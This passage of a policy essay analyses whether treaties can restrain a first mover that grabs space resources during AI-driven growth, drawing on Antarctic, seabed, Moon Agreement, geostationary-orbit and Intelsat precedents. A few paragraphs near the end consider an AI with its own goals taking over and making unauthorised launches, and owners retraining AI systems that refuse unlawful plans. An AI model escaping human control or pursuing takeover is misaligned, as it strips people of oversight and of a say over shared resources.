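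Donovan also says that the courts would not intervene, citing a 1979 Supreme Court case about President Carter's withdrawal from a defence treaty with Taiwan. Only four of the nine justices called it a political question that courts could not decide. Donovan adds that neither Congress nor the courts objected when President Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In fact, 32 members of Congress sued, though a federal judge dismissed the case. Donovan is still probably right that nobody could stop a determined president from leaving a treaty.

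Donovan's case for leaving the treaty is weaker. Withdrawal would free the United States from its own promise, but it would not oblige any other country to recognise an American claim to a crater. If China left too, the two countries would have to settle their boundaries on the Moon by negotiation or force, with fewer shared rules than they have now. Donovan mentions American intelligence from 2024 that Russia might be developing an orbital nuclear weapon. The treaty bans such weapons in orbit, and if it collapsed, Russia could deploy one openly.

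The notice period gives other countries a year to respond before the departing state is free of its obligations. That is probably enough today, since nobody could build much industry in space in a year. It would be far too short if the leader's industry were doubling every month, because it could grow thousands of times larger before the leader's withdrawal took effect.

A long notice period also makes it harder for members to keep up with countries outside the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that a country outside a treaty limiting AI starts building a data centre that would put it level with the leading members. Those members would need to free themselves from the limits in time to stay ahead. Finke therefore recommends a notice period of four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. This is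 fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that other researchers had compared. A strict limit on space mining would raise the same problem if a country that had never joined began to expand quickly.

A first mover might prefer not to withdraw from the treaty. Giving notice would alert every rival a year in advance, while a government that stayed could defend most of its company's activities as lawful use of space. Finke also argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. A treaty that nobody could leave might therefore lead to secret breaches, which would be worse for everyone else than an open withdrawal.

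### Enforcement without a court or inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an example of stronger enforcement. Its 191 members include almost every country, the International Atomic Energy Agency reports violations, and the UN Security Council can respond to them (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025). But North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later, though many governments still do not accept that it has legally left. A similar system would have little chance of stopping the richest country in the world, since this one could not stop a poor and isolated one.

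The Outer Space Treaty lacks even a system like this. It provides for visits to bases on the Moon and for consultations about harmful interference, but it has no inspectorate and no court. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in general. A separate convention on liability allows a commission to assess damage, but the commission's award is binding only if both sides have agreed that it will be. The Security Council could treat a grab for resources as a threat to peace, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions.

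States are also becoming less willing to report what they do in space. Russia has told the UN that it will no longer report its military satellites, which breaks a 50-year-old agreement on registering spacecraft (Gohd, 2026). The agreement contains no penalty for failing to report.

Negotiations over weapons have been no more successful. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) reports that UN talks on preventing an arms race in space have been deadlocked for decades over which weapons to ban and how to verify a ban. A new working group spent its first session, in April 2025, arguing about procedure. Later that year, only the United States and Israel voted against the General Assembly's annual resolution on the subject.

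Great powers keep many agreements that nobody can enforce. Finke thinks they would do so mainly to protect their reputations, at least where states cannot shut down each other's projects. But he notes that a good reputation is most valuable when countries expect to gain from trade, and that such gains are uncertain between countries with advanced AI and those without it. A first mover in space would still need foreign suppliers while it was building up. American AI companies, for instance, rely on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. Once robots could make everything at home or on the Moon, a trade embargo would hurt the first mover much less.

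In *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) compare the treaty to the League of Nations, which failed to prevent the Second World War. The two astronomers expect the treaty's wording to favour whoever arrives first, because later arrivals would have to avoid interfering with operations under way. But they blame the failure of goodwill between states more than gaps in the text, and they call the treaty "our best option to date" because an inadequate institution can also be irreplaceable. They would like the law to recognise space as an environment and make every licence conditional on environmental impact.

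Licensing would at least give national regulators something to enforce, but the most important regulator would be part of the first mover's own government. Barentine and Venkatesan have a better case than Donovan for keeping the treaty, since it places little burden on the United States now and somewhat restrains its rivals, but they do not show that it would restrain a country that no longer cared about goodwill.

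### Repairing the treaty

Most governments accept that the rules need work. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (2026) finds general agreement on this in the proposals that countries and observer organisations have sent to the UN. The difficulty is turning that agreement into law.

Under Article XV of the Outer Space Treaty, an amendment takes effect once a majority of the parties accept it, but only for those that do. The treaty has 118 parties, so 60 could adopt a limit on mining, and the United States and China could lawfully ignore it if they had not accepted it. Sandler thinks neither an amendment nor a new treaty is realistic. Some states want rights to resources while others want a share of the benefits, and some put arms control first while others want safety zones, so any deal would have to settle all these issues at once.

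Sandler doubts that customary law, the other usual source of binding rules, can fill the gap. States still disagree about what current practice permits, and even if lawyers recognised a new custom, he expects major powers would reject it where it conflicted with their interests. Voluntary guidelines do not solve the problem either. Officials at several space agencies told Sandler that they decide how far to follow the UN's sustainability guidelines by weighing the benefits against the drawbacks.

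He proposes a conference of the parties, a regular meeting of all the treaty's member states like the ones held on climate change. Such a conference can develop a treaty without changing its text. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, those interpreting a treaty take into account any later agreement between the parties about its meaning. In 2025 the International Court of Justice indicated that decisions of the climate conference may qualify as such agreements. States could use the same method to define "due regard" or "continuing supervision" without needing the US Senate to approve each definition.

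The conference would start with subjects that states already broadly agree on, such as preventing collisions, supervising companies, assigning liability and sharing information. Sandler hopes that the same diplomats and scientists, meeting year after year, would build enough trust to take on mining, safety zones and weapons. He admits that this might not happen. Decisions would need consensus, so a single state, even one with no space programme, could block them, and the great powers might stop taking part.

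Creating the conference would itself require an amendment. Sandler suggests that states could avoid this by agreeing to treat decisions of the existing UN space committee as interpretations of the treaty, but the committee's members and the treaty's parties are not the same states. His draft article also bars the conference from amending or adding to the parties' rights and obligations. The conference could therefore clarify when mining becomes appropriation, but it probably would not have the authority to set a new limit on how much one country may mine.

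*Space Sustainability* (2026) proposes adding independent monitoring and graduated sanctions, from warnings for minor violations to heavier penalties for serious ones. The proposal draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. These measures could work well against careless satellite operators, but the penalties would probably fail in the case where they mattered most, against a state that produced more than all the others combined.

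### Using a rule as an alarm

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a clear violation would make other countries more likely to intervene, which would not require a police force. A government that suspects a grab for resources has to decide whether the threat is real, persuade its allies and accept the consequences of a confrontation. If the law is vague, the first mover can call its activities routine at every stage, and each rival may wait for another to act. A clear rule gives all the rivals the same reason to act at the same time.

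Suppose that stopping a first mover takes four countries acting together, and that each independently has a 70 per cent chance of deciding that it must act. The chance that all four do so is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. If an undeniable breach of a public rule raised each country's chance to 95 per cent, the chance for all four would rise to about 81 per cent. Real governments watch one another, so their decisions would not be independent. This probably makes a public rule more useful, because each country would know that the others had seen the same breach.

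History only partly supports this argument. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, most governments agreed that it had broken the law, and a coalition drove out its army within seven months. In 2022, 141 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. Many of them imposed sanctions or sent weapons, but none sent an army to fight on Ukraine's side, largely because Russia has nuclear weapons. A first mover in space would probably have them too, so other countries would be more likely to respond to a clear breach with sanctions, sabotage or a rival building programme than with an invasion.

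These responses might be enough if they came early, while rivals could still match a growing swarm of solar collectors. A useful rule would therefore have to cover something other countries could see within the first few years.

The present treaty does poorly by this standard. It clearly forbids claims of sovereignty, but a first mover does not need to make one. It is ambiguous about using up an asteroid and gives governments only weak grounds to object to filling orbits around the Sun. After the United States said in September 2026 that it had weapons in orbit, the Center for Space Environmentalism's *CSE Opposes The Militarization Of Outer Space* called the announcement a turning point. But the treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction in orbit, so other governments cannot point to a breach of that ban unless the American weapons are of that kind.

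Violations would be harder to explain away if a rule limited a specific quantity, such as the mass a country had mined or the power it collected. Other states would still have to measure that quantity, and a company could stay just below the limit for as long as possible. A clear limit could also make war more likely if governments had publicly promised to defend it. The value of rules as warnings to other states is a reason to write more precise ones, but it offers little reassurance about existing rules.

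### Why not wait for better advice

In Forethought's 2025 paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should not wait for a much wiser AI to design the rules for space, because some opportunities to act will close before superintelligence can help. They agree that people should leave many other problems to future AI. For instance, they see little point in searching harder for new drugs now if AI will soon do it far better.

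Waiting for wiser AI to settle the rules could be too late, because people might use less advanced AI to seize power first. They would then control any later, wiser system, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance. Similarly, if a company already controlled most of the Sun's accessible energy when superintelligence arrived, the superintelligence might advise only that company. A probe already on its way to another star could also be impossible to recall. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary agreement not to launch such probes, which would give people time to consult better AI before deciding.

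Precedents are another reason to act early. Based mainly on correspondence with senior international civil servants, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by around 2027. They pointed out that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years. The text now due in 2027 is the UN working group's non-binding set of principles, so they may have overestimated its importance. Early decisions can also set bad precedents. If states agree that companies may own whatever they extract, without limit, a first mover could later cite that agreement to defend taking thousands of asteroids, so a rushed permissive rule might be worse than continued disagreement.

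The argument from time lags is easier to test. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that superintelligence might not make treaties much quicker to negotiate, since people and institutions would still have to accept them. The table uses dates from the United Nations (2002) to show how much an industry would grow in the time taken by some past delays in space law. It leaves out the years of drafting before each starting date.

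| Step | Time | Growth if industry doubles every year | Growth if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | 2 times | 4 times |
| Registration Convention, from adoption to entry into force | 1 year 10 months | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| Outer Space Treaty, from the UN's 1963 declaration of principles to entry into force | 3 years 10 months | 14 times | 200 times |
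| Moon Agreement, from adoption to entry into force | 4 years 7 months | 24 times | 590 times |

Governments might move faster in an emergency, and AI could help them draft texts and find compromises. But haste can be dangerous. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, later wrote that if the US government had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

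MacAskill and Moorhouse's last reason is that countries are behind a veil of ignorance, since nobody yet knows who will win. The United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the future's resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting them all. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

This works because the first resources a country gets are usually worth more to it than the last. Suppose that each country values a share *s* of the resources at √*s*. A country with probability *p* of winning everything expects a value of *p* from the race, so it will accept any guaranteed share of at least *p*². Its rival will accept (1 − *p*)². Together they need

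*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*).

If two countries have even odds of winning, each would accept a quarter of the resources, which leaves half to divide as a gain from the deal. If one country has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it wants at least 81 per cent and its rival will settle for 1 per cent, so they can still reach a deal over the remaining 18 per cent. The room for a deal disappears only when the winner is certain. As one country's lead grows, an agreement therefore becomes less equal well before it becomes impossible.

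States may already be starting to see which of them will be strongest. Finke puts American AI models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Barentine and Venkatesan report that the United States carried out more than half of all launches to low orbit in 2025. China would probably get worse terms now than a decade ago, though perhaps better than it would get in a few years.

The argument also depends on what the countries want. A government that mainly wants safety and prosperity gains little from its last trillion stars. One that values every additional galaxy as much as the first would be indifferent between a guaranteed share of the galaxies and the same percentage chance of getting all of them. If both sides thought this way, the formula would leave no room for a deal.

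Even a deal that both countries prefer in advance gives the eventual winner a reason to break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such promises are very hard to make credible, but hope that AI could help, for instance by letting each side verify that the other's automated forces will keep the agreement. Countries behind a veil of ignorance might sign a treaty because they don't know who will win, but without something like this verification, that uncertainty doesn't explain why the winner would honour it.

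### Whether early rules would be futile

When Moorhouse published his profile of space governance, one reader objected that it mentioned AI only at the end, although AI might determine whether anything else in the profile mattered. The reader argued that a superintelligent AI with its own goals that took over would ignore human treaties. A superintelligent AI that was aligned with human goals and powerful enough to run the world would soon produce better rules than any people had written. Work on space governance would have no lasting effect in either case.

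Moorhouse agreed with much of this. He thought that space would become important this century only if transformative AI arrived, that solving alignment was more or less a precondition for the long-term benefits, and that there was little point in speeding up space technology. But he did not accept that every earlier effort would be worthless. If people concluded before transformative AI arrived that nobody should immediately set out to settle space, he thought the chance that this would make a difference afterwards was "not quite zero". He argued that anyone confident it would make no difference should also doubt all other efforts to improve governance or change values.

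That last point is not entirely convincing, because one could reasonably expect rules about AI companies to last longer than rules about asteroids, since rules about AI companies affect who controls advanced AI in the first place. The critic also pointed out that improving health or institutions helps people now, even if AI later changes everything, whereas a plan for interstellar settlement has no value until much later. Moorhouse replied that arms control in space has near-term benefits too, and the critic accepted this. On the long-term questions, Moorhouse said he was significantly less excited about working on space than about alignment and AI governance.

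A distinction the critic made gives a better answer to the idea that aligned AI would write better rules. Some problems are hard because people do not know enough, and superintelligence could solve many of those. Others are hard because powerful people do not care enough about everyone else. Dividing space resources is largely the second kind of problem. An AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could tell them how to divide the solar system fairly, and they could still keep everything. Early rules would be unnecessary only if the AI, or the people it served, already wanted to share.

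Another objection, from a separate discussion, is that the argument for lock-in applies to much more than space. If the ownership of space could become permanent after AGI, so could dictatorships, military advantages, class divisions and the market power of large companies. Nobody can fix all of these problems within a decade. The objector concludes that if AGI is likely to make them permanent, people should deal with that danger directly instead of trying to perfect the world before AGI arrives.

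MacAskill and Moorhouse would accept part of this, since they also worry about lasting dictatorships and recommend slowing the intelligence explosion where possible. The objection is a good reason not to put space ahead of these problems, but work on space could still be useful, because rules about unclaimed resources may be easier to agree on than reforms that take power from people who already have it. Nobody owns the asteroids yet, so a government can give up some of its claim to them without closing a factory or disbanding an army. Early rules also do not need to be perfect if they can be changed later.

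An AI that is brilliant at science may well manage law and diplomacy too, and the objector found it hard to imagine one that could not. But a skilled negotiator cannot produce a treaty if the strongest party does not want one, and that party might have the best negotiator.

### Where early rules could still matter

Early rules would have the most effect if two or three powers remained close enough to threaten, trade with or copy one another. Each would have something to lose by breaking them, and the others could respond. This is a real possibility, since Stone and colleagues think it most likely that a well-resourced follower could still catch up in space. The critic of Moorhouse's profile also thought that earlier norms might help slightly if several national AI systems failed to cooperate. Rules could also matter if AGI took many decades or governments agreed to delay it, since ordinary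 diplomacy would have time to work.

Rules agreed now would have much less effect on a single country that was already far ahead. Its government could leave the treaty, reinterpret it, or break it and accept the damage to its reputation. A private company in the same position would be somewhat easier to restrain, because its home state could still seize its offices, prosecute its managers and refuse permission to launch. That depends on the government acting while it is still stronger than the company.

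The first mover's AI could provide another check. If companies train AI systems to obey the law, and those systems design the mines and run the rockets, they will have to judge whether a plan to take a thousand asteroids is lawful. Under the present treaty, they could reasonably argue that it is. A clearer rule might lead them to refuse, and the company would then have to retrain them, which some of its staff might notice and report. MacAskill and Moorhouse would go further and have AI systems refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power even when these are legal. A determined government could still have its own systems trained to comply, so this check would work better against a company than against a state.

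If an AI with its own goals had already taken over, space law would have no effect on it. Before a takeover, a rule might help people notice the AI's first unauthorised launches, but they would not need a treaty to justify stopping it. If the whole world shared control of an aligned superintelligence, early rules would matter mainly because they kept the choice about space resources open until then.

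The present treaty would probably delay a first mover and might embarrass it, but it would not stop a state that had gained a decisive lead. A better rule could change the outcome before any state gained such a lead, if other countries could see a breach and still had the means to respond. Because a better rule could matter in only some possible futures, it is hard to justify putting space governance ahead of AI safety, but easier to justify employing more than the handful of people who worked on long-term space governance when Moorhouse counted them.

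## Earlier agreements that left ownership undecided

At least five times since 1959, states have put off deciding who owns an unclaimed resource or who may exploit it. In each case, somebody could later hope to gain by ending the delay. Some of these arrangements have lasted more than sixty years, while others never took hold or are now under strain.

### Antarctica

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Some of the claims overlapped (Australian Antarctic Program, *Antarctic territorial claims*), and in 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims but kept open the option of making their own.

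The nine countries that had claimed territory in Antarctica or reserved the right to do so signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), along with Belgium, Japan and South Africa. Under Article IV, no country gives up its claim and no country has to recognise anyone else's. Nothing a country does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and nobody may make a new one. Building research stations therefore brings a government legally no closer to owning the land, so it has less reason to race others to build them.

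The Antarctic Treaty freezes only legal claims. The United States has run a station at the South Pole, where most of the claimed sectors meet, since before the treaty, and can stay there as long as it likes. But the treaty limits the advantage of controlling a site by banning military bases and letting the main parties send observers to any station at any time. The Outer Space Treaty, by comparison, requires visitors to a lunar base to give notice.

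The negotiators of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty left minerals out because they thought the subject premature, according to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, which contains a later minerals convention and an introduction to it. In 1970 companies began asking whether they could prospect in the surrounding ocean. The treaty's consultative parties, the countries with a vote at its meetings, urged everyone to hold off while they worked on rules. In 1988, after six years of negotiation, they adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions.

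The convention could take effect only if every country with a territorial claim joined it. In May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not join, and France soon took the same position. The grounding of the *Bahía Paraíso* off the Antarctic Peninsula and the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska had drawn attention that year to the risk of polar oil pollution. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade records that 19 states signed the convention and none ratified it.

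The consultative parties then banned mining altogether, in the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991). The ban has no end date, and the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls the idea that it lasts fifty years a common misconception. From 2048 any consultative party can ask for a review conference, but three-quarters of the consultative parties, including every country that held that status in 1991, would have to ratify any change to the ban. Any proposal to lift the ban must also come with a binding system for deciding which mining is acceptable. If a conference adopted an amendment and it had not taken effect within three years, a country could leave the protocol on two years' notice. Even if a conference met and voted in January 2048, no country could leave this way before 2053.

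Most of the signatories benefited from the deferral. The claimants kept their claims without having to defend them, and the two superpowers gained access to the whole continent. Countries outside the treaty gained least. Those that join later get a vote only if they carry out substantial research in Antarctica, which few poor countries can afford. Malaysia campaigned at the UN from 1983 for a system open to everyone, but joined the treaty in 2011.

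The mining ban has been easy to keep because thick ice covers nearly all the rock and nobody has shown that mining there would be profitable. Krill fishing has been harder to restrict. Ships already catch these small crustaceans around Antarctica, and Heilprin (2026), in *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*, reports that governments left their October meeting without new marine reserves or revised fishing rules, while pressure to expand the catch was growing. The dispute shows some of the same governments struggling to restrict an existing industry after they had agreed to ban mining when no mining industry existed there. It is not an example of a deferral breaking down, since states never banned krill fishing.

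### The deep seabed

Polymetallic nodules, rocks that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, lie scattered across large areas of the ocean floor. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind. Under this principle, no state owns the resource, and an international body manages it for the benefit of all.

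The UN General Assembly (1969) followed with a moratorium, declaring that until an international regime existed, states and persons were bound not to exploit the area's resources and no claim to them would be recognised. The UN General Assembly's *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969) gives the vote as 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions. The United States and most other industrial countries voted against it, and such resolutions do not bind states. A year later the UN General Assembly (1970) adopted, with no country opposed, a declaration of principles that made the seabed the common heritage of mankind but did not repeat the explicit ban.

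The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority to apply this principle. Anyone who wants to mine needs a contract from the Authority and the sponsorship of a member state. Under the original design, an applicant had to propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority would then choose one half and keep it for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Applicants had good reason to divide the area fairly because they didn't know which half they would get.

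Industrial countries liked other parts of the design much less. The convention capped production, partly to protect countries that mined the same metals on land, and could require companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise. President Reagan refused to sign. By 1993 the convention had enough ratifications to take effect, but nearly all came from developing countries, so the Authority would have had little money and few companies to regulate.

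Governments therefore rewrote the mining rules in 1994. They dropped the production caps and compulsory technology transfer, and required the Enterprise to begin with joint ventures. They also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Most industrial countries accepted these terms, but the US Senate has never voted on the convention. The developing countries kept the principle and the reserved areas, but gave up much of the power that the 1982 text would have given them.

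Congress had already prepared for the United States to act alone by passing the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which was meant to apply until a treaty took effect for the country. The act disclaimed sovereignty over the seabed, much as Congress did for asteroids in 2015, and barred commercial mining before 1988. Nobody mined after 1988 either, because metals from land were cheaper. The lack of mining is therefore weak evidence that anyone was obeying the moratorium.

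That changed in April 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for mining in international waters. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) reports an analysis by the news organisation Mongabay of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich stretch of the Pacific between Mexico and Hawaii. Companies have obtained or applied for American rights there over an area about half the size of the one designated for mining under the international system. Most of the applications came within eighteen months, whereas the Authority has been issuing exploration licences for 25 years. Some of the areas overlap with those the Authority has already contracted out or reserved for developing countries.

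By late 2026 American officials were close to their first decisions. In September they certified an exploration application from The Metals Company, a Canadian firm applying through its American subsidiary. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the public had not seen the documents (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). The company expected a ruling on both its exploration licence and its commercial recovery permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). On 4 December a second applicant, Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026), announced that officials had found its exploration application fully compliant.

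The United States has also begun leasing the seabed in its own waters, where its right to do so is much clearer. One company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*).

Nobody has yet mined the seabed on a commercial scale, so there have been no profits to share. An American permit to mine in international waters would protect a company against American rivals, but it would not oblige other countries to accept the company's title, and members of the convention have promised not to recognise claims made outside it. The company could still take the nodules, and it might empty the areas reserved for developing countries.

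### The Moon Agreement

During the seabed talks, negotiators at the UN committee on outer space were working on the same principle. The Moon Agreement of 1979 makes the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, and also applies to every other celestial body in the solar system except Earth. Article 11 bars anyone from owning natural resources "in place", which some lawyers read as allowing ownership after extraction. The parties promise to set up an international regime to govern exploitation when it "is about to become feasible". The regime would manage the resources and share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and countries that had contributed to exploration.

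The agreement thus postponed the hard bargaining until mining was about to become feasible, without defining when that would be or appointing anyone to announce it. It also did not clearly settle what countries could do in the meantime. American negotiators maintained that it imposed no moratorium and that a company could therefore start mining before the regime existed. Opponents feared that in practice no company would invest without knowing the rules.

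The timing was also poor. Under Article 11, countries must agree on the division when mining is about to become feasible. By then, they probably know which companies are ready and therefore which terms would favor them.

The Moon Agreement had 17 parties in 2025, after Saudi Arabia had left, or about one for every seven parties to the Outer Space Treaty. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025), a report from a left-wing British think tank, attributes the agreement's failure in the United States to the L5 Society, a group of space settlement enthusiasts that campaigned against ratification. The campaign can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviet Union never signed either. The Space Review's *Space mining* names the common heritage principle as one of the main reasons many states refused to join. In 1980 those states could see what the principle might involve, because the draft seabed rules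 included production limits and compulsory sales of technology.

A country that expected to mine had little to gain by joining the Moon Agreement, because it would have accepted a duty to share the benefits in return for rules that did not yet exist. It gave up nothing by staying out. None of the four countries that now let companies own what they extract in space is a party to the agreement. The countries that hoped for a share can cite it but have received no income from it.

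The principle still has supporters. According to an article in The Space Review, Norway has told the UN working group on space resources that the seabed authority's achievements could be particularly relevant, and Austria and Belgium have made related arguments. The article describes benefit-sharing as a safeguard against companies that could become more powerful than states. But the authority has never had to share proceeds from a working mine, so its record offers only limited support for the principle.

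### The geostationary orbit

The geostationary orbit became valuable as soon as anyone could reach it, because a satellite there stays above one point on the equator and a fixed antenna on the ground can always point at it. The first commercial geostationary satellite entered service in 1965. But satellites that are close together interfere with each other if they use the same frequencies.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that coordinates the use of radio, gives priority for orbital positions to whoever files first. A government notifies the ITU of a planned satellite, and governments that file later have to avoid interfering with it. The priority lapses if no satellite enters service within a set period, now seven years. An operator that meets the deadline can keep the position indefinitely, without owning the orbit, by replacing the satellite when it wears out.

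Countries without satellites could see the best positions in geostationary orbit filling up. Against this background, eight equatorial countries claimed the segments of the orbit above their territory in the Bogotá Declaration of 1976. They said that foreign satellites needed their permission to stay there, and described the segments above the high seas as the common heritage of mankind. The claim failed, but Colombia's constitution still lists its segment of the orbit as part of the country.

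Developing countries had more success at the ITU. Conferences in 1977 and 1983 gave countries orbital positions for broadcasting satellites, and in 1988 members adopted a plan that guaranteed each country at least one position, with frequencies for a satellite serving its own territory. These allotments do not depend on who is ready first. First-come filing continued in other frequency bands, so established operators gave up little that they were using.

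A country benefits from a reserved orbital position only to the extent that it can use it, and many countries have never put a satellite in theirs. Filing first could be more profitable, even for a small state. Around 1990 Tonga, which had no satellites, filed for sixteen positions under the ordinary procedure. After other users protested, it settled for six, which it then offered for rent.

The philosopher James Schwartz has proposed a similar system for materials in space, in which states would hold mining rights and could transfer them. Ternier, in *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, worries that this would strengthen national appropriation, and tends to favour rules modelled on the seabed regime. Her concern fits the history of filing, in which registering a place led to lasting control of it. But the ITU's allotments gave every country something definite, which the seabed regime has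 yet to do.

### Intelsat

In the early 1960s, the United States was ready to build the first commercial satellite network and had a long technical lead. The government created a private company, Comsat, to run the American part of the business. European governments wanted access to the network but were unwilling to accept permanent American control before they had industries of their own.

They solved this by making the first agreements temporary. The interim arrangements of 1964 set up Intelsat, an international consortium that owned the satellites jointly. Comsat managed it and began with 61 per cent of the investment and votes. Countries that joined later could together take up to 17 per cent, which would reduce everyone else's share in proportion, so Comsat's share could not fall below 50.6 per cent (0.83 × 61). Comsat could block any decision, but to pass important ones it also needed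 support from partners with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes.

The interim agreements required a report by January 1969 on permanent arrangements, which were meant to take effect a year later. The definitive agreements took effect in February 1973, three years late and about eight and a half years after the interim ones had opened for signature. They tied each member's investment to its use of the system, limited any one member to 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board and replaced Comsat as manager over the following years. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

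Both sides gained from waiting. The United States got a global network quickly, and its manufacturers won most of the early contracts. The other members got to renegotiate after they had learned how satellites worked and what the business was worth. They also had bargaining power, because an international telephone call needs a ground station at each end. The network would have been worth little to Comsat if its foreign partners had refused to connect to it.

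In the Forethought podcast episode *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Rose Hadshar discusses a paper in which she and MacAskill draw on this history. For space resources, the most useful part may be that the deadline came with a working interim arrangement. The United States could start building at once, and the other countries knew when they could reopen the terms. But the United States would have had much less reason to give up its majority if it had been able to run the whole system alone.

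### Whether deferral survives profit

These cases suggest that states can leave ownership undecided while exploitation is unprofitable, but find this much harder once exploitation becomes profitable. The table compares this hypothesis with the five cases.

| Resource | Rule while the question stayed open | Has exploitation paid? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minerals | Voluntary restraint, then a binding ban | No | Ban in force |
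| Deep seabed | Non-binding moratorium, then international contracts | Not yet, but companies expect it to | United States processing its own licences |
| Moon and other bodies in the solar system | Unclear | No | Promised regime does not exist |
| Geostationary orbit | Priority for whoever files first, later with reserved positions | Yes, since the 1960s | Still nobody's property |
| Satellite network (Intelsat) | Temporary agreement with an American majority | Yes | Permanent agreement replaced it in 1973 |

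Antarctica fits the first half of the hypothesis. The seabed fits the second half only loosely, since the United States began to act on its own before anyone had made money from mining there. It seems to have done so because it expected mining to be profitable and wanted a supply of metals that China did not control. A deferral meant to last until mining becomes profitable might therefore start to fail several years before then.

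We can learn less from the Moon Agreement. Few countries joined, even though nobody could mine the Moon at the time, so a lack of profit was not enough to make postponing the ownership question work. Countries with space programmes objected to the principle that would guide the later decision, and they lost nothing by refusing to join.

The geostationary orbit is the clearest evidence against the hypothesis. Operators have made money from it for about sixty years, yet states have not divided it into national property. Operators can manage without title because the filing system gives them a secure place. They also have a strong reason to respect that system, since operators that do not coordinate can ruin each other's signals. Using a position does not use it up, so a later government can in principle assign it to someone else.

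A defender of the hypothesis could reply that states left ownership open but settled the question that mattered, which was who could use the orbit, mostly in favour of those who came first. This is a fair reply, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep space resources available for later generations. Asteroid metal is gone once a company has used it, and a first mover could be content with a treaty that left ownership of the asteroids undecided for another century, because it could mine them in the meantime.

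Intelsat also counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, because a profitable temporary arrangement gave way to one that was less favourable to the leader. The change followed terms set in advance and happened while the leader still needed its partners. Five cases, only two of them profitable, are too few to establish a general rule. But in both profitable cases the strongest user benefited from restraint, and a first mover with fully automated industry might not.

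### How much faster an AI-driven expansion would be

In all five cases, no one's use of the resource grew nearly as fast as automated industry is forecast to grow. Three of the cases have produced no commercial mining. The geostationary orbit had one working satellite in 1964 and has between 500 and 600 now, so the number has doubled about every seven years. In Binder's model, an automated economy doubles roughly every year, and in Shulman's example, the stock of machines doubles every month.

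Diplomacy at this pace would be very slow compared with an industry that doubled every year. During Intelsat's interim period, the shortest of the delays, such an industry would have grown about 360-fold. It would have grown about 8,000-fold in the 13 years between the seabed moratorium and the 1982 convention, and about 2 million-fold in the 21 years between the first company inquiries about Antarctic minerals and the signing of the ban.

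These comparisons exaggerate the problem somewhat, since growth would start more slowly than this. Governments can also move faster than they usually do. After deciding to ban Antarctic mining, they negotiated the protocol in just under a year, but ratifying it and bringing it into force took more than six years after that. Nobody mined Antarctica in the meantime, but an industry doubling every year would have grown nearly eightyfold.

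States can avoid this last delay by applying rules provisionally before ratification is complete. They adopted the revised seabed rules on 28 July 1994 and began applying them on 16 November, less than four months later, while ratification continued until 1996.

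## Proposals to keep space resources in reserve

Some philosophers want the world to leave other stars alone for now because they think nobody yet knows what would be worth doing with them. They think people should use the delay to find out. Governments, by contrast, left the ownership of Antarctica and the seabed open mainly because they could not agree.

### The long reflection

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord imagined that humanity would first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a very low level, which he called existential security. People could then take their time to work out which future they wanted before creating it. He named this middle stage the long reflection. *Long reflection*, an entry in an online reference work, lists estimates of how long it might take, from "centuries (or more)" in Ord's book to perhaps a million years, which MacAskill suggested in a 2018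 interview.

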